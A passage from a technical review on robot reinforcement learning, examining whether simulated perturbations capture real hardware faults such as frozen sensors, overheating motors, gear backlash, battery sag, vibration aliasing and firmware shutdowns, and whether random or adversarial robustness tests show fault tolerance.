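The second robot in the 2024 study is the Fetch arm, which has seven joints and has to move its gripper to a random point. Schoepp and colleagues gave it a sensor fault and a joint fault. The shoulder's position sensor always read −1.5 radians, whatever the true angle. The elbow overshot every commanded movement by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

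| Fault | Trained policy, at once | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Slipping elbow, PPO | −2.0 | −29.2 |
| Slipping elbow, SAC | −3.0 | −24.3 |
| Frozen shoulder sensor, PPO | −47.7 | −47.7 |
| Frozen shoulder sensor, SAC | −47.9 | −50.3 |

With the slipping elbow, the trained policies still did far better than untrained networks, because the overshoot showed up in the sensor readings and the policy could correct it at the next step. With the frozen sensor, PPO did no better than an untrained network, and SAC did only slightly better. A 3-degree movement error and a frozen sensor aren't equally severe, so the comparison doesn't prove that sensor faults are worse in general. But it fits the one-variable example, in which a constant error shifts the robot a little and a stuck sensor removes the feedback.

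With the sensor fault, further training helped PPO only if it started again with a new network. After 50,000 steps, its return was −20.0 with the new network and still −47.3 with the old one. The old policy was nearly deterministic, so it probably repeated the same useless movements and learned little from them. Even the new network did much worse than the policies with the slipping elbow, which all ended with returns between −0.8 and −0.7.

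When Schoepp and colleagues simulated the frozen shoulder sensor, they also passed its error on to the gripper position, a step that a simple wrapper could easily miss. The arm's software calculates the gripper position from the joint angles, so a wrong shoulder angle also produces a wrong gripper position. A wrapper that froze the shoulder angle but left the gripper position correct would simulate a different robot, one with a second, working sensor that tracks the gripper.

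Both faults are still simplifications. The false angle of −1.5 radians is fixed in advance, so the reading jumps when the fault begins, unless the shoulder is already at that angle. A sensor that freezes at its last true reading would start with no error and might be harder to notice. The slipping elbow is supposed to represent gears with broken teeth, but a gear with one broken tooth would slip only when that tooth came round. A wrapper could imitate this too if the engineer knew the gear ratio and the position of the damaged tooth.

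### Motors that lose part of their strength

A motor can weaken by any amount, and several motors can weaken at once. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, represent this with one number per joint, its health h, which runs from 0 for a disabled joint to 1 for a healthy one. The simulator multiplies each command by the health of its joint:

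executed action = h × commanded action

A real robot has no sensor for h, so Zhang and colleagues train a small network, HealthNet, to estimate it. HealthNet receives the current observation and the last ten observations and actions, and checks for joints that respond less than they should. During training, the simulator supplies the true health values for comparison. The policy then receives the estimates along with its normal observation and can shift work from weak joints to strong ones.

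The tests set the health of the damaged joints to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, usually for a whole episode. On the simulated Walker, which has six joints, Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of up to three damaged joints, which gave 1,545 conditions per task, including the healthy one. For the quadruped Go2 and the two-legged robot Cassie, they sampled 1,840 conditions per task, with up to eight of twelve joints damaged. They compared three policies: one trained on healthy robots, one trained with weakened joints but no health estimates, and one trained with both.

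| Task | Trained on healthy robots | Trained with weak joints | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (return) | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2 on flat ground (return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie on flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with weak joints alone helped little, and not at all on the stacking task. The policy with health estimates did best in every task, and it beat the policy trained on healthy robots in 82% to 94% of conditions, depending on the robot. The largest relative gain was from 3.9 to 40.5, on Cassie with six to eight damaged joints, but it is less dramatic than it looks because the starting value was close to zero. All results are averages over only three random seeds.

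Some of the advantage may come from HealthNet's ten-step history rather than from its estimates of joint health. The policy trained with weak joints doesn't have that history, so it has less information to work out what is wrong. But a variant with a single health value for the whole robot reached only 82% of the full method's performance, compared with 75% for a variant without health estimates in the policy's input, so knowing which joint is weak also seems to matter.

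How well this model represents a weak motor depends on the type of control. When the actions are torques, multiplying them by 0.5 halves the torque, and a health of 0 leaves the joint limp. On Go2 and Cassie, however, the actions are target angles, which Zhang and colleagues define as offsets from a default pose:

target angle = default angle + scale × h × commanded action

In this model, a health of 0.5 halves the distance between the target and the default angle, but the motor still holds the new target with its full strength. With the stiffness and load used above, a motor that delivers half of its torque would let the joint bend by 0.5 radians, but the modeled joint bends by only 0.25 radians, like a healthy one. At a health of 0, which is meant to represent a disabled joint, the joint stays near its default angle and helps to hold the robot up. In this respect it behaves more like a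 joint held in place by a spring than one with a dead motor.

The simulator could imitate a weak motor more closely by multiplying the controller's stiffness and damping by h, which reduces every torque in proportion. HealthNet learned to recognize joints whose targets had moved. A weak motor produces a different pattern, in which the error grows with the load on the joint, so HealthNet's estimates might be wrong for a motor that is actually weak. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and left real hardware, locked joints, delays and combined faults in sensors and motors to future work.

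## Which hardware faults do these perturbations miss?

A standard perturbation can usually imitate the end result of a fault, such as a joint without torque, but it is much worse at imitating how the fault arises, develops and spreads. An ordinary simulation leaves out what these depend on, which may be a physical state such as temperature, a connection between parts, the timing of real hardware, or the software inside a motor driver. Some faults are also missed because nobody knows they exist.

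| Fault | What the policy receives | Closest standard perturbation | What the simulation lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated motor | Normal readings until the torque disappears | Random motor strength | Temperature |
| Worn gearbox | An angle whose error depends on the load | Noise on the angle | Play between the gear teeth |
| Sagging battery | Many joints that lag during hard effort | Fixed strength factor | A shared supply voltage |
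| Bad encoder | A wrong body speed, and often a normal-looking angle | Error in one reading | Other programs that use the encoder |
| Vibrating motion sensor | A slow motion that isn't there | Random noise | Vibration and real sampling |
| Loose connector | Several readings that freeze together | Independent dropped values | Shared wiring and real timing |
| Driver protection | A joint that stops responding | Torque set to zero | The driver's software |
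| Memory error | Correct readings, but the policy itself has changed | Noise on the action | The stored network and program |

### Heat and wear

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current in its copper windings. The windings produce heat at a rate equal to the current squared times their resistance, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per °C, so a winding that is 80 °C hotter has about 31% more resistance and gives off that much more heat at the same current.

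When heat raises the motor's resistance by 31%, its torque stays about the same because the driver controls the current and raises the voltage to compensate. At a fixed voltage, the extra resistance would reduce the current in a stationary motor by 24%. The joint weakens only when the driver has no voltage to spare. Until then, the motor behaves almost normally, so a policy without a temperature reading gets no warning before the thermal protection cuts in.

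The Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped that weighs 16 kg, shuts down when any of its 12 motors reaches about 86 °C. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the robot walked at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load until it stopped. With a policy trained without regard to heat, it walked for 19 minutes. With a policy trained to keep the motors cool, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the limit. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is very large, even though the room was 4 °C warmer for the second policy.

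A simulated test with random motor strength would miss this fault, partly because each episode is too short. According to Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 W of heat in a motor raises its temperature by only about 0.5 °C in 20 seconds, although it would eventually raise it by about 20 °C. The 19-minute walk is as long as 57 20-second episodes, and the motors would start each episode cool. The library by Chen and colleagues can weaken motors gradually, but it does so according to elapsed time, so a resting motor would weaken as fast as one under heavy load.

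To close the difference, the simulator needs a temperature for each motor. The model that Ségas and colleagues built has 13 temperatures, one for each motor and one for the body. For each motor, it applies this balance:

heat capacity × rate of warming = heat from current + friction + standby heat − heat lost to the air and to neighboring parts

For a hip or thigh motor at temperature T (in °C), the current produces 0.494 × torque² × (1 + 0.00393 × (T − 25)) watts of heat. A steady 10 Nm produces 49 W at 25 °C and 61 W at 86 °C. Heat also flows between the thigh motor and the calf motor beside it. When Ségas and colleagues removed this path from the model, the typical error in the hottest motor's temperature rose from 0.85 to 6.68 °C.

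Windings can also overheat in seconds, long before the motor's case is hot. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid called PM-01 to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. Their simulation gives each of 18 weaker joints a counter I between 0 and 1, where ρ is the torque as a fraction of the motor's stall torque:

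rate of change of I = ρ / (1 s) − I / (5 s)

The counter fills in 1.1 seconds at full torque and in 2.6 seconds at half torque. It never fills below a fifth of full torque. Training penalizes the policy when the counter for an arm joint passes 0.8. Ongan and colleagues estimated the counter's settings from failures of the real robot but didn't compare it with measured temperatures, so it is more of a safety margin than a temperature estimate. Liao and colleagues list heat protection among the things that training for their Berkeley Humanoid should simulate.

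Wear changes a machine more slowly still. Gear teeth need some clearance to turn, and the clearance grows as they wear. When the load on a joint reverses, the motor turns through this gap, known as backlash, before the teeth touch on the other side. If d is the motor's angle (after the gear reduction) minus the joint's angle, β is the width of the gap and K is the stiffness of the gearbox, a simple model is:

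| Position in the gap | Torque on the joint |
|---|---|
| d > β/2 | K × (d − β/2) |
| −β/2 ≤ d ≤ β/2 | 0 |
| d < −β/2 | K × (d + β/2) |

*COMPAct* (2025), on the design of 3D-printed actuators, reports gaps of 0.010 radians in a single-stage gearbox and 0.046 radians in a more compact two-part design. On a lower leg 30 cm long, 0.046 radians moves the foot by about 1.4 cm. Measuring the gaps required two encoders, one on each side of the gearbox. A robot with only the motor-side encoder can't detect the gap, so the policy receives a joint angle that is wrong by up to half of β.

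Random noise on the angle is a poor substitute for backlash. A backlash error keeps the same sign while the load pushes in one direction and flips when the load reverses, for example as a foot lands. The gear teeth also hit each other when the load reverses, and noise in a reading can't produce that impact. A simulator can include both effects if it treats the motor and the joint as separate bodies linked by the rule above.

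Knowing how β grows is harder. In the 60-hour endurance test by Chi and colleagues, an actuator lifted a small pendulum about 108,000 times. The play increased, but the efficiency dropped at first and then returned almost to its original level, so power consumption would have been a poor warning of wear. Holding the pendulum takes at most about 2.5 Nm, a light load for an actuator they also tested at 20 Nm. Walking, with its repeated impacts, might wear the same gears much faster. Chi and colleagues also say they have not studied the effect of heat on the printed plastic enough, so a wear model for this robot might also need to include temperature.

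### A shared battery and a shared encoder

All the motors on a robot usually draw on one battery. Its voltage drops when they draw a large current, so hard work by the legs can also weaken the arms. On PM-01, Ongan and colleagues measured a peak of 2.11 kW of mechanical power during the jump, while the battery dropped from a nominal 51 V to 34.7 V. In their simulation, the voltage moves towards this value with a time constant of 0.1 seconds:

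voltage = 51 − 0.0375 × (sum of all joint torques), but never below 30

A total of about 435 Nm, if sustained, would bring the simulated battery down to 34.7 V, or 68% of the nominal voltage. The simulation then multiplies each motor's stall torque and its no-load speed (the speed at which it can no longer produce torque) by 0.68. The effect on a joint depends on how fast it is moving, as this calculation for an ideal motor shows:

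| Joint speed, as a share of the normal no-load speed | Available torque, full battery | Available torque, sagging battery | Strength factor of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| 60% | 40% | 8% | 27% |

A wrapper that multiplies the motor's strength by 0.68 is accurate for a stationary joint but greatly overestimates the strength of a fast-moving one. It also weakens the joints all the time, whereas the battery weakens them just when they are working hardest. In the policy's observations, the battery's effect appears as joints across the whole body falling behind their targets during a jump and recovering a moment later.

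Even when the battery is full, a simulator's torque limits can allow more torque than the real motor can deliver. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), on a one-legged robot that does flips, points out that many training programs use one fixed torque limit for all speeds. Policies then learn to rely on combinations of torque and speed that the motor can't produce.

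A slow loss of charge seems easier to tolerate than a sudden sag. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) flew racing drones under neural-network control three times in a row on one battery, which was nearly empty by the third flight. The smaller drone, flown by their most general policy, passed 31 gates every time, and its reward fell by only 2%. These policies had trained with randomly varied motors, so randomization may be enough to handle a slow loss of charge. But each flight lasted only 12 seconds, so the tests provide no evidence about aged batteries.

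An encoder is another part with several users. The policy receives the joint angle, but so does the joint controller, and the state estimator may use it to work out the speed and tilt of the body. Suppose an encoder reads 0.1 radians too high, and the policy asks for an angle of 0.5. If friction and load are negligible, the result depends on where the error enters:

| | True joint angle | Angle that the policy receives |
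|---|---|---|
| Real encoder, also used by the joint controller | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrapper that alters only the observation | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On the real robot, this fault puts the joint in the wrong position while the reading looks correct, whereas the wrapped simulation changes only the reading and leaves the joint where it should be. A policy could pass the simulated test by ignoring the odd reading, which would not help on the robot. To imitate this fault, the tester has to add the error before the joint controller uses the angle. Ongan and colleagues do something similar by varying the zero position of every motor by up to 0.035 radians, which they class as a property of the actuator.

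The error can also affect the motor's current. Many drivers power the windings according to the rotor angle measured by an encoder, and an error in the electrical angle multiplies the torque by the cosine of that error. In a motor with 14 pairs of magnetic poles, a 3-degree error at the rotor is a 42-degree electrical error, which reduces the torque by about a quarter. If the electrical error exceeds 90 degrees, the torque acts in the wrong direction.

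The path through the estimator is less obvious. A simple estimator assumes that a foot on the ground stays put, and calculates the speed of the body from the motion of that leg's joints. Suppose a quadruped trots at 1 m/s, with two feet on the ground at a time, and the estimator averages the speeds that the two legs imply. If a frozen encoder makes one leg appear motionless, the estimate drops to 0.5 m/s whenever that leg is on the ground and returns to 1 m/s when it is in the air. A policy told to walk at 1 m/s would speed up and slow down with every stride. (A real leg has several joints and a real estimator also uses the IMU, so the error would be smaller and more complicated.)

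Perturbing a single joint reading does not produce this false speed unless the tester also runs the estimator. For the same reason, Schoepp and colleagues carried the error from their frozen shoulder sensor through to the gripper's position. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) measured errors that spread in this way, although none of the robot's encoders was faulty. During a fast turn on the spot, the feet deformed, which made the leg geometry less accurate, and the IMU became noisier. At the worst moment, a standard estimator gave the body's roll as 1.74 degrees when the true value was 2.49.

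A fault in one part can also corrupt the data from parts that still work. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports that after one rotor was disabled on a small four-propeller drone, the unbalanced torque made the drone spin fast and vibrate. This distorted its laser scans and made its position estimate less accurate. A wrapper that only removes one rotor's thrust would reproduce the spin but still give the policy the drone's exact position.

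### Vibration, sampling and timing

When acceleration exceeds an accelerometer's fixed range, the sensor returns the largest value it can, which is called clipping or saturation. During early fast flights by Ferede and colleagues, propeller vibration exceeded the sensor's limit of ±16 g (16 times the acceleration of gravity). They mounted the flight controller on soft gel pads, which absorbed the vibration but passed on the drone's slower movements.

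Clipping can shift a sensor's average reading as well as add noise. A hovering drone's accelerometer should read 1 g on average. In a hypothetical example, a vibration of 20 g makes the true value swing between −19 and +21 g. A sensor limited to ±16 g cuts 5 g off each upper peak but only 3 g off each lower one, so the average reading drops to about 0.59 g. An estimator that used this average would calculate that the drone was accelerating downwards at 4 m/s². After one second, its speed estimate would be wrong by 4 m/s unless another sensor corrected it.

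A simulator of rigid bodies and smoothly spinning propellers produces no 20 g vibration, so the one line of wrapper code needed to clip a reading would never take effect. The missing data are measurements of vibration at the sensor for different motor speeds.

Gyroscopes also can't measure rotation above a certain speed. *Saturation-Aware Angular Velocity Estimation* (2023) describes a robot that exceeded this limit while tumbling down a hill, mostly when it was in the air. The sensor's readings were therefore worst during the fall, when accurate ones mattered most. A simulated push normally leaves the gyroscope accurate however fast the body turns.

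Vibration can also disguise itself as slow motion. A sensor sampled 200 times a second sees a 190 Hz vibration only once every 0.95 cycles. To the computer, 0.95 of a cycle forwards looks the same as 0.05 of a cycle backwards:

sin(2π × 190 × n/200) = −sin(2π × 10 × n/200) for every whole number n

The vibration appears in the readings as a 10 Hz oscillation, an effect called aliasing. The policy receives ten readings in a row with an error of one sign, then ten with the other. If it responds to these errors, it shakes a robot that was steady. Errors from random noise would cancel out over far fewer readings.

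*Flight-Ready LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Embedded Drone Platforms* (2026) reports this problem on a flying drone, where vibrations between 100 and 300 Hz aliased into readings taken at 200 Hz. The aliased vibrations and a small error in the estimated direction of gravity together produced 6.6 m/s of peak-to-peak noise in the vertical speed. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of about 1.6 Hz reduced this noise to 2.1 m/s. Such a filter would reduce the false 10 Hz oscillation to about 16% of its amplitude. But a vibration at 199 Hz would appear at 1 Hz and keep about 85% of its amplitude.

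Filtering before sampling is safer. The gyroscope in *TinySense* (2025), a sensor package for insect-sized flying robots, was accurate when held in the hand, but its designers suspected that aliased propeller vibration was corrupting its readings in flight. They switched on the sensor's built-in filter, which removes vibrations above 42 Hz. Clipping and aliasing are strictly speaking design faults, since neither involves a broken part. However, a loose mount or a chipped propeller could cause the same problem in a robot that had flown well for months.

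A simulation can show aliasing if its time steps are short enough. *Optimized Kalman Filter based State Estimation and Height Control in Hopping Robots* (2024) simulated a hopping robot's accelerometer at different sampling rates. The error in the estimated position and speed grew without limit at rates between 10 and 100 Hz, but stayed bounded between 600 and 3,360 Hz. An ordinary simulation that calculates the motion 200 times a second, however, can't represent a 190 Hz vibration.

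Most simulations also pause the robot while the policy calculates its next action, whereas a real robot keeps moving. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists irregular communication delays and motor heating among the effects that simulators leave out.

Irregular timing, or jitter, creates errors that depend on the motion. ANYmal's software calculates joint speed from successive angles, normally 5 milliseconds apart. If a joint turns at 4 radians per second and one reading comes 1 millisecond late, the joint has moved 0.024 radians instead of 0.020. Software that divides by 5 milliseconds then gets 4.8 radians per second, an error of 20%. If the next reading is on time, the interval is only 4 milliseconds and the result is 3.2 radians per second. The same jitter causes no error when the joint stands still, whereas standard noise is equally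 large whether or not the joint is moving.

Bending or vibration can separate a connector's contacts for a few milliseconds or longer, and every message in that time is lost. On the MEVIUS quadruped, where all 12 motors share one link, a loose plug at the computer could cut off communication with all of them at once. If a wrapper drops each motor's reading independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of losing all 12 in the same step is 10⁻²⁴, so the test would practically never include this fault.

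Aljalbout and colleagues name packet loss as a cause of the reality gap but don't measure how long the interruptions last. A laboratory could measure them by recording the arrival time of every message during hours of normal operation, then replay the interruptions in simulation. This would work for interruptions that don't depend on the robot's movements.

### Driver software and memory

A motor driver runs its own program, or firmware, which may limit the current, ignore commands that change too quickly, or switch the motor off to protect it. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that manufacturers rarely give users access to this firmware and that general simulators therefore leave it out. When the firmware intervenes, the policy receives no message about it, only sensor readings from a joint that no longer follows its target, which could just as well be caused by a broken gear or an obstacle.

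A wrapper can set a joint's torque to zero, but the tester has to guess when the firmware would cut the torque, whether it would fade or stop at once, and whether the motor would restart on its own. On the Go2, one hot motor shuts down the entire robot, so a test that disabled only the hot joint would be much too easy. Aljalbout and colleagues describe another common safety function that gradually brings the robot to a safe stop when messages are missing for too long.

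Random packet loss may never trigger a motor driver's timeout, which stops the motor when commands stop arriving. If the driver normally receives 250 commands a second and times out after 100 milliseconds, 25 commands in a row must be lost to stop the motor. When a wrapper drops each command with a probability of 10%, the chance of losing any particular run of 25 is 10⁻²⁵. A connector that opens for 100 milliseconds triggers the stop every time. Engineers can account for this behavior in simulation by measuring the driver's reactions on a test bench or by running its actual firmware against the simulated robot.

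Memory errors affect the policy itself. A computer stores each number in the network as a row of bits, and a fault in a memory chip or a stray particle of radiation can flip a bit. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The observations are still correct, but the network responds to them differently until somebody reloads it.

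Noise on the action doesn't imitate a damaged weight, because the weight's effect depends on the observation. But the error is easy to inject directly. The network that controls Berkeley Humanoid has about 191,000 weights and other constants, going by the layer sizes Liao and colleagues give. A tester could flip the highest exponent bit of each one in turn and run a short episode each time, which would take fewer episodes than the 220,000 in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues.

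It is harder to find out how often such errors happen and what else they affect. A program crash alone, like those on the underwater vehicle Sentry, isn't enough to tell whether a flipped bit or an ordinary programming mistake was the cause. A flipped bit outside the network could also freeze the whole control program. The motors would then stop receiving commands, and the outcome would again depend on the driver firmware.

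### Faults that the policy causes

Many of the faults above depend on what the policy does, whereas a standard test applies the same perturbation to every policy. The heat in a motor grows with the square of the torque, so a gait that alternates between 0 and 20 Nm heats it twice as much as one that holds a steady 10 Nm, although the average torque is the same. The Go2 policy that caused overheating in 19 minutes walked in a crouch, which loads the calf motors heavily. The cooler policy walked with straighter legs and drew 142 W instead of 244 W.

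For a fault that the policy can cause, both numbers in the earlier formula for falls depend on the policy π:

falls per hour = λ(π) × q(π)

Here λ(π) is the number of faults per hour while π is in control, and q(π) is the chance that such a fault makes the robot fall. A test that introduces faults at random measures only q. On the Go2, q is probably close to 1 for any policy, since no gait can keep a robot walking after it has shut down. Such a test would rate the two policies as equally bad, but they differ in λ. One had about three shutdowns per hour of loaded walking, and the other had none in almost three hours.

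The simulator has to calculate the temperature from the actions of the policy under test. Replaying a recorded fault doesn't solve this problem. If a tester recorded the shutdown after 19 minutes and imposed it on the cooler policy, the test would penalize that policy for heat it never produced.

These perturbations can also miss problems with batteries and cables. In early tests by Ongan and colleagues, the jump drew so much current that the PM-01 robot browned out, which means its voltage fell too low for it to keep running. They then added the battery to the simulation and penalized low voltage during training, and the robot had no further brownouts in hardware trials. It completed the whole monkey-bar sequence in 14 of 15 trials. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the battery model alone would have helped. They also limited the total torque in each limb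 to protect its cables.

Penalizing torque during training can reduce motor heating even without a thermal model in the training simulation. Ségas and colleagues simulated the Go2 with a 5 kg load in 30 °C air and predicted that its hottest motor would eventually reach 131 °C with the ordinary policy, 72 °C with the heat-aware policy, and 80 °C with a third policy trained with a plain penalty on squared torque. The penalty gave most of the heat-aware policy's benefit, but a thermal model was still needed to predict that the motor would stay below its temperature limit.

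Training a policy to avoid overheating can make it worse on difficult terrain. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a thermal model into the simulator Isaac Gym and kept the motors of a real robot below their limit under a 3 kg load. Ségas and colleagues report that the robot lasted 27 minutes instead of 7. But it walked cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on stairs and steep slopes. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network that adjusts the actions of an ordinary walking policy according to the temperature.

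### Could a better simulator include these faults?

The examples largely support the objection that all these faults can be simulated once somebody understands them. Simulations have already included thermal models, a sagging battery and aliased sensors. Even a wrapper could simulate some faults. For overheating, it could read each motor's torque from the physics engine, update a temperature at every step, and cut the power at 86 °C. With a simulator fitted to healthy robots, Bjelonic and colleagues didn't need to randomize the dynamics.

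The few lines of code are useful only if their parameter values are right, though, and finding those values takes most of the effort. Ségas and colleagues fitted their model to two runs of more than four hours each and compared 1,129 versions of its structure. They then tested it on 21 other runs, which totaled about 39 hours and included a second robot. The average error was below 1 °C, even though ten of the runs ended in a thermal shutdown. This is strong evidence that the model is accurate for the Go2 indoors, but another type of robot would need its own measurements.

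A model can also fit the data with the wrong parameter values. Doubling every heat source, heat capacity and cooling rate in the thermal model does not change the predicted temperatures, so Ségas and colleagues also measured the electrical power. When they fitted the model to temperatures alone, it estimated the robot's standby power at 18 W, while the measured value was 44 W.

Data from healthy machines may not be enough to simulate a failing part. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* used flights with a failed rotor to determine how strongly the air slows the drone's spin. Engineers would similarly need to test damaged parts to simulate a cracked gear or a corroded connector, and two damaged parts of the same type may behave quite differently. The Go2's thermal model predicts when the robot will shut down, but it doesn't describe a motor already damaged by overheating.

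Testers can model a fault only after somebody has noticed it. Ferede and colleagues discovered the clipped accelerometer during test flights, *TinySense* reports that its gyroscope was accurate only when held in the hand, and Ongan and colleagues set their heat model from real failures. In each case, the problem appeared in the hardware before anyone explained it. Simulation can reproduce such faults in principle, but standard wrappers can't unless a tester adds the necessary states, connections, timing and software.

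## Does surviving random or worst-case perturbations show that a policy will survive faults?

It does only if the perturbations included the effects of the fault and the policy really can handle all of them. Many robustness tests meet neither condition. The reasoning from a perturbation test to a fault has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The policy performs acceptably under every perturbation in a set U.
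2. The effect of the fault is one of the perturbations in U.
3. So the policy performs acceptably under the fault.

The argument is valid, so any trouble has to come from the premises.

### Is the fault in the set?

Suppose a tester lets an adversary change every joint reading by up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), and the robot stays upright. Later, an encoder sticks at 0 while the true joint angle is 0.3 radians. The error is six times the tested limit, so premise 2 is false. The robot might still survive, but the test is no evidence that it will.

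Raising the bound to 0.3 radians would include the stuck encoder in the set, but it would also let the adversary falsify all twelve readings of a quadruped at once. If the joints never move more than 0.3 radians from zero, the adversary could hold every reading at zero, and probably no policy would pass. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) describes the same dilemma in training, where a large set can make a policy overcautious and a small one can leave it taking risks. A better set for this fault would allow one reading to be wrong by any amount and keep the other eleven correct.

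Sets of altered actions also leave out some faults. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) multiplies actions by factors that stay fixed for a whole episode. This reasonably models permanently weak motors, but the method would need reformulating for delays or saturated actuators. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes the same limit on the change to the action at every step, and a worsening fault could exceed that limit.

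A policy designed to handle random noise may still fail after a tiny loss of motor strength. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recompute an example that the control theorist John Doyle published in 1978. The system is unstable, and its controller is mathematically optimal for the given random noise. The controller would no longer stabilize the system if its commands became 2% weaker or 0.07% stronger. Designing the controller for stronger random disturbances makes these margins smaller.

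As with the stuck sensor in the one-variable example, the reason is that noise enters the loop from outside, whereas a change in motor strength alters the feedback itself. When Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the commands by a random factor during training, the margins widened, but normal performance got somewhat worse. Doyle chose his example to show how small the margins can get, so most robots should have wider ones. Still, the example shows that a controller designed for heavy noise does not necessarily tolerate a slightly weak motor.

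### One broken joint among twelve

With domain randomization, a fault can lie inside the range and still never turn up. Suppose a training program draws the strength of each of twelve motors independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Every possible single-joint weakness is then in the set. The chance that exactly one joint is below 0.1 and the other eleven are above 0.9 is:

12 × 0.1 × 0.1¹¹ = 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹

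A nearly dead joint on an otherwise healthy robot occurs in only about one episode in 83 billion. Although 72% of the draws contain at least one nearly dead joint, the average strength is 0.5, so the policy mostly trains on robots that are weak all over. It almost never trains on a healthy robot either, because all twelve strengths exceed 0.9 in only one draw in a trillion.

A neural network can generalize to combinations it wasn't trained on, so perhaps a policy that can walk with twelve weak motors can also walk with one dead motor and eleven strong ones. But a robot with one dead motor is lopsided in a way that most of the training robots are not, and a random test drawn from the same distribution would be just as unlikely to include it. Ten thousand successful episodes would therefore provide almost no evidence about this fault. Narrowing the range of motor strengths to between 0.9 and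 1.1 would make the simulated robots close to healthy, but it would exclude the fault altogether.

The solution is to sample single-joint faults deliberately. For example, the program could leave the robot healthy in half of the episodes and otherwise pick one joint at random and set its strength below 0.1. Each joint would then be nearly dead in about 4% of episodes. In its tests, *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) cuts the power to one randomly chosen joint five seconds into each 25-second run.

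### Searching for the worst case

A tester can search for harmful perturbations instead of waiting for random sampling to produce them. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues built this search into training with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Glossop and colleagues later tested on the cart-pole. RARL's adversary is rewarded for lowering the policy's reward, so the policy practices mostly under the conditions it currently handles worst.

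In the notation used earlier, the ideal is the policy π with the highest worst-case return:

choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, M) over all M in U

If even the minimum is acceptable, premise 1 is true. But finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A practical adversary finds a bad case, but the true worst case may be worse. One failure therefore disproves premise 1, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove it.

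Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* that random testing can miss failures. They attacked an ANYmal walking policy that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The policy had been trained with randomized physics, noise and pushes, but a learned sequence of small errors in its observations destabilized it on flat ground.

Shi and colleagues also attacked a simpler policy in simulation, with pushes of up to 100 N along each axis. At first the adversary could push sideways in only one direction, and it made the robot fall. They retrained the policy with these pushes, then tested it against a new adversary that could push from both sides. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side left out of the retraining. Since training against pushes from one side didn't protect the robot from pushes from the other, it is weak evidence that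 a robot would cope with a failed knee joint.

Their attacks also leave out most hardware faults by design. They ignore encoder errors, which they consider negligible in modern encoders, and regard extreme joint-torque failures as uncommon. They favour smooth attacks because the errors of a real state estimator rarely jump back and forth. This makes sense for a robot without faults, but a loose connector can change a reading abruptly.

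Another difficulty is choosing what to reward the adversary for. A walking policy earns much of its reward by matching the commanded speed, so an adversary rewarded only for lowering the policy's return may just make the robot walk at the wrong speed. Shi and colleagues instead penalize their adversary for every time step that the robot stays upright.

Averages can also hide a collapse. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker measure robustness by plotting return against a physical quantity and dividing the area under the curve by the width of the tested range. In an invented example, two policies are tested over a range of motor strengths. The first earns 900 everywhere. The second earns 960 over 95% of the range and nothing over the remaining 5%, where the robot falls at once. The second policy scores higher, with 912 against 900. A test at ten evenly spaced strengths might miss the 5% where it fails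 and give the second policy 960. To support premise 1, the tester should also report the lowest return and test more closely wherever the curve starts to drop.

### An adversary that breaks joints

An adversary can also cause the faults themselves, which makes premise 2 much easier to satisfy. In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this with the two robots from *ROBEL*, the three-fingered hand D'Claw and the quadruped D'Kitty. A damaged joint froze at a random angle and ignored all commands, and its angle sensor returned zero. They excluded angles that would make the task impossible, such as those where a finger jams the valve D'Claw has to turn.

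Training alternates between two steps. The policy is first trained for a set number of episodes with the current damage. The program then searches for damage that the updated policy handles badly. It disables each joint in turn, selects the one whose loss reduces performance the most, and repeats the search for a second joint. The policy always receives a list of the damaged joints, so it can learn a different movement for each case.

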